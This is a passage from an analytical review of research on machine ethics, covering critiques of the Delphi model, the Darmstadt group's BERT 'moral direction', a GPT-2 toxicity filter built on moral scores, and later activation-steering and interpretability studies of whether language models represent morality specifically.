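The ethicists also tested Delphi with 152 questions about moral disengagement, the psychological term for the ways people excuse themselves from their own standards. Delphi rated most bad acts described in euphemisms as wrong, but it rated almost all those presented as serving a higher purpose or as someone else's responsibility as acceptable. The sample is small, though Jiang and colleagues report a similar failure in which Delphi rated genocide as okay "if it creates jobs". Despite training on 1.7 million judgments, Delphi evidently still had much the same weakness as the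 Moral Choice Machine, which scored harming people as acceptable when flattering adjectives were added.

### Can a system that judges only describe?

Jiang and colleagues call Delphi a descriptive model, because it predicts what people would say about a situation. Talat and colleagues reply that no such system can be purely descriptive. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The training data record what some people think, so at best they describe those people's morality.
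2. Delphi goes beyond this record, because it gives a judgment on any situation a user types in, including situations that nobody in the data judged.
3. A moral judgment states how people ought to act or how the world ought to be, which makes it normative.
4. Anyone who builds a system to give such judgments therefore helps to create and reinforce norms, whatever they intend.

The step from the third point to the fourth is the weak one. A program that prints the normative statement "stealing is wrong" could be predicting that most people think stealing is wrong, which is not a normative claim. Jiang and colleagues make this reply in a revised version of their paper. They compare Delphi with the World Values Survey, whose researchers report people's moral views without endorsing them. Claiming that everyone should follow the majority would require a further argument, which they say they do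 not make.

The comparison is only partly convincing. A survey gives the population, the question and the share of people behind each answer, while Delphi gives only a verdict. For example, Fraser and colleagues report that an early version of Delphi responded to "aborting a baby" with "It's murder", and a later version with "It's acceptable". They also cite a 2021 poll in which 59% of Americans wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases and 39% wanted it to be illegal. A survey would report both figures, but a user would not learn from either of Delphi's answers that people disagree.

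Users also took Delphi's outputs as actual moral judgments. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, the Allen Institute for AI first presented Delphi as a "moral machine", and visitors soon got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements. Delphi also rated spending 15 million dollars on one's children's Christmas presents as acceptable, but spending 15 billion as wasteful. Within days the institute added a disclaimer, and then terms that users had to accept before asking anything.

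The Delphi team did not keep to description either. They tested the model on about 8,000 statements that a certain group has a certain human right, such as "poor people have the right to own property". The model disagreed with 1.3% of them, and the team counted every disagreement as a sign of bias. If they had aimed only to describe what people think, a disagreement would have been an error only where people agreed with the statement. The team then trained a new version on additional judgments, many of them about gender and race, which cut the figure to 0.7%. They acknowledge that they applied normative standards here, and there are good reasons to do so. But this means that Talat and colleagues are right about Delphi as the team developed it, even if their general argument proves less than they claim.

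### The problem with averages

Talat and colleagues' second argument is against averaging many people's moral judgments into one verdict. They cite a contest that Francis Galton described in 1907, in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess came very close. Averaging worked because the ox had a weight that anyone could check. They argue that moral questions have no such answer, and that an average mostly returns the majority view or the status quo. Their example is prejudice against Roma people, which majorities hold in some parts of Europe. They also object that nobody can debate with an average, though debate and dissent are how societies change their morals, as they did over slavery.

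They add that conflicting judgments are no problem in a description of a society but make a poor basis for a single ethical system. Jiang and colleagues call this objection philosophically mistaken. The American philosopher John Rawls, whose work inspired Delphi, proposed starting from people's considered judgments, which often conflict, and adjusting judgments and principles to each other until they agree. Conflicting judgments can therefore lead to consistent principles. This answers the objection in theory, but Jiang and colleagues admit that Delphi does not carry out this adjustment.

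Fraser and colleagues tried to find out whether Delphi had acquired a consistent outlook by giving it questionnaires that psychologists use on people. They had to adapt the questions because Delphi could only answer good, bad or neutral. They also used several wordings of each question to reduce the effect of phrasing.

Delphi's answers favored personal autonomy over religion and community. Of the five concerns in Moral Foundations Theory, they gave the most weight to care and fairness and the least to loyalty. They supported every statement that everyone's welfare counts equally, but none that allowed harming someone for the greater good. Fraser and colleagues conclude that this is roughly the outlook of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, who probably supplied most of the training judgments. The researchers compared Delphi's answers with published findings about such groups, not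 with the crowd workers' own views, so the match is indirect.

Delphi's answers were less consistent on concrete cases. It approved of diverting a runaway streetcar so that it kills one worker instead of five, although it had rejected harm for the greater good. It labeled 11 of 16 merely odd acts wrong, including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad. It also condemned all five disgusting but harmless acts in another set, such as a family eating its dead dog. People who base their morality on autonomy and harm tend to tolerate such acts.

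These results support the claim that Delphi describes some people's morality, but they also show how narrow the description is. The team wanted diverse judgments, but the finished model gives one group's view. Fraser and colleagues suspect that majority voting on the labels removed the other views. They also doubt that a better description would settle how a machine should behave, because that does not follow from knowing that 70% of people think an act is right and 30% think it is wrong.

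### How far the argument reaches the Darmstadt work

The argument against Delphi does not apply to much of Turan's work. Her team checked the model's scores against people's answers and said the scores were not meant to be used as advice. This is close to ordinary social science, and Talat and colleagues themselves mention surveys of different populations as the standard way to get a descriptive picture. Measuring the norms in a body of text is legitimate in the same way, just as a historian can count how often newspapers condemn divorce without condemning it.

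The comparison with a survey is also weak here. Survey researchers choose their respondents, but nobody sampled the writers of BERT's training text. The scores may therefore measure norms without anyone being able to say whose they are, and the failures across languages and countries make this more than a theoretical worry. Retraining a model on a known collection, as the team did with the Reuters news, is better because the source of the text is at least clear.

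In the same 2022 paper, Schramowski and colleagues also used the score prescriptively. As another model generated text, they blocked words that would make the text score too low. They say the aim is text that does not violate "our norms", although elsewhere they say the norms come from an unknown group of people. The moral direction only provides the score. By setting the threshold, the researchers made the normative decision that low-scoring text should not appear.

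There may be excellent reasons to block threats and slurs, but they concern the harm that such text does to people, and a high correlation with survey answers does not provide such a reason. BERT also scored eating meat about as low as stealing, so a filter that uses its scores to block text about theft could also block a recipe containing meat.

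## Experiments that steer language models along moral directions

### Filtering GPT-2's words

Schramowski and colleagues tested their text filter on GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 wrote the text and BERT's moral direction scored it, one word at a time:

1. GPT-2 proposes its most probable next words.
2. The filter adds each candidate word to the text so far, including the user's prompt, and gives the whole sequence a moral score.
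3. It removes the candidates whose sequences score below a fixed threshold.
4. It always keeps at least five candidates, ranked by score, so that GPT-2 has something left to choose from.

The team tried three thresholds. They intended −0.5 to exclude subjects such as murder, and 0 to exclude everything negative, including lies. They used 0.5 to see whether the filter could push the text towards approved subjects.

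The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 sentence openings, some already toxic. GPT-2 completed each opening ten times. The Perspective API, a commercial program that detects rude and disrespectful comments, rated the completions. The table gives the chance that at least one of several outputs was toxic. PPLM is a rival method that adjusts GPT-2's internal state using a separate toxicity classifier.

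| Method | No prompt | Toxic prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, standard sampling | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| GPT-2, wider sampling | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| PPLM | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Filter, threshold −0.5 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Filter, threshold 0 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Filter, threshold 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.06 |

On toxic prompts, the filter with a threshold of 0 lowers the chance of a toxic output from 0.87 to 0.31. Part of that drop is unrelated to moral scores. Because the filter discards words, the team let GPT-2 propose more candidates than usual, and this change alone lowered the chance to 0.71. Against this fairer baseline, the filter removes 56% of the risk instead of 64%. PPLM removes 44% relative to standard sampling, though its figures cover only 10,000 of the prompts. The filter still removes more of the risk than PPLM, but by a smaller margin.

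Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.5 makes almost no difference on toxic prompts, probably because the prompt counts towards the score. If the prompt already scores very low, nearly every candidate falls below the threshold, and the filter keeps only its minimum of five.

The researchers did not measure fluency. They print sample outputs, and some read badly. One contains the line "If they persist they will continue". GPT-2 also produces such loops without a filter, so a few samples are weak evidence of whether the filter harms fluency. But a model can avoid toxicity by writing nonsense, and a toxicity rating alone would not reveal this.

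The result is also limited by the use of the Perspective API as the judge. The API measures rudeness, so the test provides no evidence that a threshold of 0 removes lies. The team concedes that the API may also be biased.

### Letting users correct the scores

The filter applies BERT's scores without correcting their mistakes. The Darmstadt group had already considered how users might correct them. In *Alfie*, Turan, Schramowski and colleagues (2020) presented a talking robot with an animated face that answers questions such as "Should I …?". Alfie replies "no" if the moral score is below −0.1, "yes" if it is above 0.1, and otherwise stays neutral. It occasionally asks whether the user agrees and stores the reply so that the researchers can later retrain the scores. Turan and colleagues report no results from such retraining, so it is unclear whether the corrections would have worked.

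Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) tested corrections in *Revision Transformers*. Schramowski and Kersting were co-authors, but Turan was not. Their system leaves the language model unchanged and stores corrections separately as text. When a user asks a question, the system finds the stored entry with the most similar embedding. If the cosine similarity is above 0.875, it places that entry before the question in the model's input.

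The researchers used Delphi's training data in place of real users. On its own, the language model T0 gave the right verdict on 63% of the questions. With all 398,468 stored examples it reached 86%, and it did equally well with a selection of 29,825. The researchers then added about 3,000 more examples for questions that had no close match in the store, which raised accuracy to 91%.

Friedrich and colleagues take the 63% accuracy as confirmation that language models contain a moral direction. This is weak support because guessing between two verdicts could get about half of them right. The improvement from feedback mainly shows that the model follows a similar example when given one. No single user would supply 30,000 corrections. All the simulated feedback also came from one dataset, so the experiment did not test what happens when users disagree.

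### Adding a direction to a model's own state

Neither the filter nor the store of corrections changes how the language model itself works. Later researchers intervene there. While a language model processes text, it holds a long list of numbers for each word, called the hidden state, which every layer of the model updates. In activation steering, researchers add a chosen direction to the hidden state while the model runs. They usually find the direction by averaging the hidden states for two contrasting sets of sentences and subtracting one average from the other. If *v* is this difference, scaled to length 1, and *h* is the hidden state, the steered state is

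*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

The number α sets the strength of the push along *v*, and a negative α pushes the opposite way. With invented numbers, if *h* is (2, 1), *v* is (0.6, 0.8) and α is 5, the new state is (5, 5). Its projection onto *v* rises by α, from 2 to 7.

If adding a direction to a model changes that model's answers, the direction can influence its judgments, which a correlation with people's answers can't establish. Using BERT to judge GPT-2's text is a different test, because BERT could be an excellent judge even if GPT-2 had no moral direction of its own.

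*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* applies the technique to the five concerns of Moral Foundations Theory, in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The paper cites Schramowski and colleagues twice. It first lists them among researchers who examine only a model's output, a description that does not fit their work on the moral direction. It later credits them, more accurately, with showing that embeddings reflect people's moral judgments.

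The researchers used about 200 short scenarios for each concern, plus a similar number about breaches of social convention, and computed one direction per concern. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled. In all 35 combinations of a concern and a model without instruction tuning, posts about the concern outscored comparison texts more than 55% of the time. The researchers describe the directions as "highly separable", but 55% is a low threshold because chance would give 50%.

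To test steering, the researchers added each direction at various strengths while the models answered a moral foundations questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, the answers on that concern rose and fell almost in proportion to the strength. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a small push in almost any direction may change answers roughly in proportion, and the researchers had picked the layer that responded best in each model. It is more telling that steering also shifted the models' answers about political ideology as psychologists would expect, with loyalty, authority and purity linked to conservatism.

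Two studies from September 2026 show that results depend heavily on how researchers build and apply a direction. In *Echoes of Deeds*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) asked eight models to choose for a fictional person. In one case, Alex has received €30 by mistake and can return all of it, half or nothing. The prompt first describes an unrelated good, neutral or bad deed from Alex's past. Good deeds made the models more likely to choose the most moral option, while bad deeds usually had little effect.

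La Cava and Tagarelli then computed the direction from neutral to good histories and added it to prompts with a neutral history. Adding it at about a tenth of the hidden state's usual size raised the probability of the most moral choice by up to 17.1 percentage points. Subtracting it lowered that probability by up to 16.4 points. In seven of the eight models, adding the direction had a stronger effect than telling the model about a good deed. Scores on general ability tests fell by about 1% on average, so the steering did not work simply by damaging the models.

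The other study had less success with steering. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, gave six models a Norwegian moral foundations questionnaire and compared their answers with those of 1,282 Norwegians. Three models failed an attention check, including both that specialise in Norwegian. Some of these three had average scores that looked quite human, although their answers barely depended on the content of the questions.

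Telling the other three models to answer as an ordinary Norwegian respondent brought them 44% to 77% closer to the Norwegian average. The measure is a squared distance that gives more weight to gaps where Norwegians differ little among themselves. Activation steering only flattened the differences between the five concerns. Andersen and Dichas built each direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and added it at a fixed layer, so their result counts against that simple version of the technique but does not refute the work that used hundreds of scenarios and a chosen layer.

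### Is the direction specifically moral?

A direction can change a model's moral answers without being specific to morality. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) set out to test this in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. A part of a model that affects how it completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" could be responding to moral content, to judgments of conduct by any standard, or just to the word "morally". The researchers do not cite Turan's papers, so their study is evidence about the Darmstadt claim rather than a reply to it.

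The researchers wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in only a few words, with one phrase better than the other. Five people who did not know the study's purpose rated 242 pairs, and the researchers kept the 227 on which at least four raters agreed with the intended reading.

| Standard | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting or mocking a crying child |
| Prudence | 37 | Inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip |
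| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting or avoiding the host at a party |
| Aesthetics | 24 | Trimming or hacking the hedges of a historic mansion |
| Evidence | 24 | Verifying or trusting a surprising statistic |
| None (descriptive) | 40 | The harvest after steady rain or severe drought |

The experiments covered 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. A phrase's moral score is the probability that a model gives to words such as "good" and "right" as the next word, minus the probability it gives to words such as "bad" and "wrong".

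The first experiments concern attention heads, small units that carry information from earlier words to later ones. The researchers ran a model on the worse phrase of a pair, replaced one head's output with its output for the better phrase, and measured how much the model's verdict changed. Using an earlier set of 73 moral pairs, they picked the ten heads in each model that seemed most specific to morality. These heads also appeared specific to morality when compared on neutral phrases about things like the weather. In 13 of the 14 models, their share of the total effect was 1.3 to 2.1 times as large on moral pairs as on neutral ones.

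Liga and colleagues then repeated the comparison on the new pairs, with the other norms as the control. For a pair *i*, the share of head *h* is the size of its effect divided by the summed effects of all heads:

share = |*e*(*i*, *h*)| / Σ |*e*(*i*, *h*′)|

The ten heads that had seemed most tied to morality mattered about as much for verdicts about other norms, such as those involving tents and hedges. Across the 14 models, the ratio of their combined share on moral pairs to their combined share on pairs about other norms was 1.00 when the prompt included the word "morally" and 0.90 when it did not.

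Disabling these heads removed about 23% of a typical model's preference for the better phrase in moral pairs and 28% in pairs about other norms. On 400 scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, it removed 37% to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads. The heads therefore contribute to moral judgments, but also to judgments about other norms.

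In the experiment closest to Turan's work, Liga and colleagues computed a direction by subtracting the average hidden state for the worse phrases from the average for the better ones, using only the pairs about prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and evidence. Adding this direction to a model made its verdicts more favourable on moral, other normative and descriptive pairs alike, in all 14 models. For example, a direction computed from phrases about tents, party guests and hedges made models more approving of mocking a child and more positive about a drought. A direction computed from moral pairs alone is similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.94.

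A specifically moral part exists, but it is small. When the models had to complete a phrase with "is a matter of", their answers matched the standard chosen by the raters 81% to 92% of the time, so they can evidently distinguish morality from manners. The researchers removed a direction linked to moral words from eight of the models. In seven of them, this reduced the preference for the better phrase by 2% to 11% in moral pairs, and by less or not at all in other pairs. The models also sometimes judged leaving a child's seatbelt unfastened more harshly than leaving one's own, and in such pairs they never did the reverse to a significant degree.

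If BERT's embeddings have a similar structure, "approval direction" would be a better name for what Turan and her colleagues found. Their method gives some support for that name. Two of the templates that define the direction are about whether an action is polite and whether it is recommended, which are matters of etiquette and often of prudence. The actions in the user study included eating dirt, drinking water and travelling to Finland, and people who say that they should not eat dirt are probably thinking of their health. The correlation of 0.78 therefore shows that the model tracks what people approve of in general, but doesn't separate moral approval from other kinds. This weakens the claim about moral norms but not the descriptive claim about approval. However, Liga and colleagues studied text generators, and a sentence encoder such as Sentence-BERT may work differently.

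They call their findings compatible with *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, and the two do conflict less than it may seem. A model can have directions for care or loyalty, which distinguish what a text is about, as well as a shared direction that distinguishes good from bad. One of their experiments illustrates the difference. Steering models along a direction from the other norms to moral phrases made them more likely to call something a moral matter, but it did not make the models' moral verdicts more favourable. The separate foundation directions support Park and colleagues' view that morality has several dimensions, but they don't show that the single direction from "don't" to "do" is a moral one.

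The best evidence on the other side comes from La Cava and Tagarelli, who compared their moral direction with one derived from favourable histories that had nothing to do with morality. The moral direction had the larger effect in 14 of 16 comparisons, by up to 23.4 points. If models represented only good and bad in general, the two directions should have worked about equally well. However, the comparison favoured the moral direction, because the researchers had chosen the layer partly because the moral direction did better there than favourable content, and the two kinds of history came from different datasets.

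The two studies also measure different behaviour. La Cava and Tagarelli had models choose between actions, whereas the shared machinery that Liga and colleagues describe mainly concerns verdicts in words such as "good" and "wrong". When Liga and colleagues had models choose between two options, disabling the ten heads had a clearly larger effect than disabling random ones in only about half of the models. Choices may therefore depend on something more specific than verdicts do. La Cava and Tagarelli did not try a direction derived from prudent or polite conduct, which would test this more rigorously than one derived from favourable events.
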